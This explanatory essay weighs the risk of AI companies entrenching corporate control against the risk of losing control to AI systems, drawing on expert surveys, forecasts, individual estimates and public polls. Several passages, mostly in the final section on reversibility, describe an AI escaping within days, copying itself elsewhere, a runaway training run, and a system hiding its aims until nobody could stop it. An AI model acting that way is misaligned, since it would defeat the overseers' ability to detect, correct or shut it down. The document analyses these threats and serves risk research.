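A shorter time horizon strengthens the case that corporate control is the greater risk if companies can entrench themselves with roughly the technology they have now. It strengthens the case for AI itself if entrenchment takes decades while a capable AI system could escape within days.

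The last row assumes that people eventually undo nine in ten cases of corporate control but never recover from loss of control. It also keeps the harm of corporate control at 1, which is too low, because permanent domination is worse than domination that ends. If permanent domination were ten times as bad, the threshold would return to 15.

### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It published its fourth survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before the summer's break-ins. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median respondent saw a 10% chance of future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median in 2023 was 5%. The new mean was higher than the new median, at 18.3%, because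 some respondents gave very high figures.

The wording makes this a poor measure of claim two, because a respondent could count permanent rule by a company as disempowerment of the human species. The 10% may therefore include some of the danger from corporate control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which presents the 2023 survey, shows that some respondents got a narrower question about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Their median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered each version, but the result suggests that many had no settled estimate. Another version had a time limit of 100 years, and no version had a limit of five years.

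AI Impacts also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Between 69% and 72% of respondents thought that growing inequality and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations each deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. This gives some support to people who fear AI's owners more than AI itself, but the question about rulers concerned governments rather than companies. Respondents may also be more concerned about a likely harm than about a worse one they consider improbable.

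Only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations produced a response, and worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. In the 2023 survey, about 40% of respondents gave a disaster at least a 10% chance. In an online discussion, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the true share would be about 20% if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others. On the same assumption, the 51% in the latest survey would fall to about 26% of the field.

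People who choose to attend an event about AI risk differ even more from researchers as a whole. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Skill at building AI doesn't guarantee knowledge of its dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. For example, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with these ideas. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people read more about them.

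In a small survey of 103 researchers by the technology site Cybernews in October 2026, about 30% thought it highly plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Yet most expected the main dangers to come from how people use AI, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports.

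### Comparing both risks on one scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of the two risks. It is based on a Delphi study run in late 2025, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. Over three rounds, 272 experts assessed 24 risks and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030.

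If companies and governments took no new precautions, the average estimate was 18% for power centralization and about 17% for misalignment. This is effectively a tie, because the 95% confidence interval for the 18% figure ran from about 12% to 25%. With cost-effective precautions, the estimates fell to 11% for power centralization and 9% for misalignment.

The categories match claims one and two only loosely. Power centralization included governments and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so its 18% covers more than corporate control. The misalignment figure may cover less than claim two, because a separate category, dangerous capabilities, included some of the danger from disobedient systems. That category had the highest estimate, at 21.5%. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, so the two figures come from partly different groups of people, and specialists may overestimate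 the danger they study.

A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as authoritarian lock-in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. They may have had the $100 billion threshold in mind, or assigned high probabilities too readily.

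In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel of AI experts about a much worse event, in which AI directly caused the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Assuming slow progress, the median estimates were 0.08%, 1% and 2%. Because this event is so much worse, the 1% estimate for 2030 doesn't contradict the Delphi estimates.

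The panel also saw a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. The chance of the AI catastrophe by 2040 must lie between the 1% for 2030 and the 5% for 2050, so losing the two democracies is five to 25 times as likely. The catastrophe is therefore the greater risk to anyone who thinks it would be more than 25 times as bad. Many people would probably think so, since countries have recovered from dictatorship.

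The forecasts don't exactly match the two claims, though. A terrorist could use AI to cause the catastrophe, and a democracy can fail without any company taking control.

80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover as the most pressing problem and includes extreme power concentration among the most pressing. The ranking is mainly advice about where people should work, so it also reflects how many people already work on each problem. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration.

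### Individual estimates

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). If the risk were constant each year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about 5% over five. If the risk grew as AI improved, the chance by the end of 2031 would be lower.

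Christiano appears to expect trouble sooner. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more. Both were interviewed by Palisade Research, a nonprofit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that safety staff were overrepresented, and that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. Other estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe range from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by LeCun.

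Such a wide range of estimates among people who know the field suggests that nobody has a reliable method. Insiders' estimates are still some evidence, because insiders have seen systems that outsiders haven't, and a company gains little when an employee says its product may kill everyone. But these figures cover only the risk from AI itself, so Hubinger could consistently believe that corporate domination is even more likely.

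### What the public thinks

Polls in autumn 2026 found that many Americans feared AI and distrusted the companies that make it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. In a later poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Much of the gap probably comes from the wording, since a person can be concerned about a danger without considering it a high risk. The later poll also found that 54% saw a high risk of greater economic inequality and 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI.

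In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). About eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

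Evidence about who people expect to benefit from AI is older and narrower. In a 2025 survey of more than 1,400 Californians by the advocacy group TechEquity, 59% expected AI to benefit mainly the wealthiest households and corporations, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*.

Two polls came closer to distinguishing sources of harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of 2,051 adults worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order. These results don't clearly support claim one, because using AI to harm others includes misuse by scammers and terrorists, which falls under neither claim.

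These polls are better evidence of what voters will support than of how dangerous AI companies or AI systems are. They suggest that a politician could win support for restraining both.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics of AI companies argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in "Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them.

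Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about the immediate harms. This is good evidence that worrying more about one danger doesn't make people worry less about another just after reading a few headlines, but it doesn't show what months of such coverage would do.

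The experiments also didn't measure legislators' attention, which matters more for the dispute about corporate control. A voter can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee that spends weeks on a bill about frontier models can't spend them on cloud computing or mergers. Testing whether the warnings displace other work would require tracking hearings, staff time and bills before and after the warnings began. The warnings could also help if they made Congress willing to regulate the industry at all.

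### What could be undone

Governments have often undone corporate dominance, as they did with Standard Oil, the trunk airlines and the East India Company. The difficulty depends on what the company controls. A rival with a better product can end a company's market lead without government help. Legislators can end a company's legal protection. Control over the government is the hardest to reverse, because the government can then no longer step in.

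AI could make that last kind of control permanent. 80,000 Hours expects people with extremely concentrated power to use AI to secure it, and automated police and surveillance would be obvious tools. Dictators die, and their successors often quarrel or change course, but an AI system might keep following its founders' instructions indefinitely.

A company might also become permanently dominant by growing faster than everyone else for long enough, which 80,000 Hours calls outgrowing the world. A company that earned 1% of world output and grew by 50% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would have about 6% of world output after five years, half after 12 and 99% after 24. Since no company earns even 1% today, this route to permanent control would almost certainly take until after 2031. Governments would have years to tax the company or break it up, unless they had already come to depend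 on it.

Loss of control also varies in how reversible it is, and extinction would be permanent. OpenAI stopped its runaway training run in September within hours. Even a system that had copied itself elsewhere would need electricity and chips, so people could switch off the data centres it used if they could identify them and tolerate the disruption. They might not be able to tolerate it if hospitals, banks and power grids depended on the same system.

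The two risks may also differ in how much warning they give. A company's growing power over a government is usually visible in contracts and laws, but an AI system with its own aims would have a reason to hide them until nobody could stop it. That is a reason to prepare early for loss of control, even if it is less likely. This reason is weaker if the company has built secret loyalties into its software, because the public might then get no warning of either danger.
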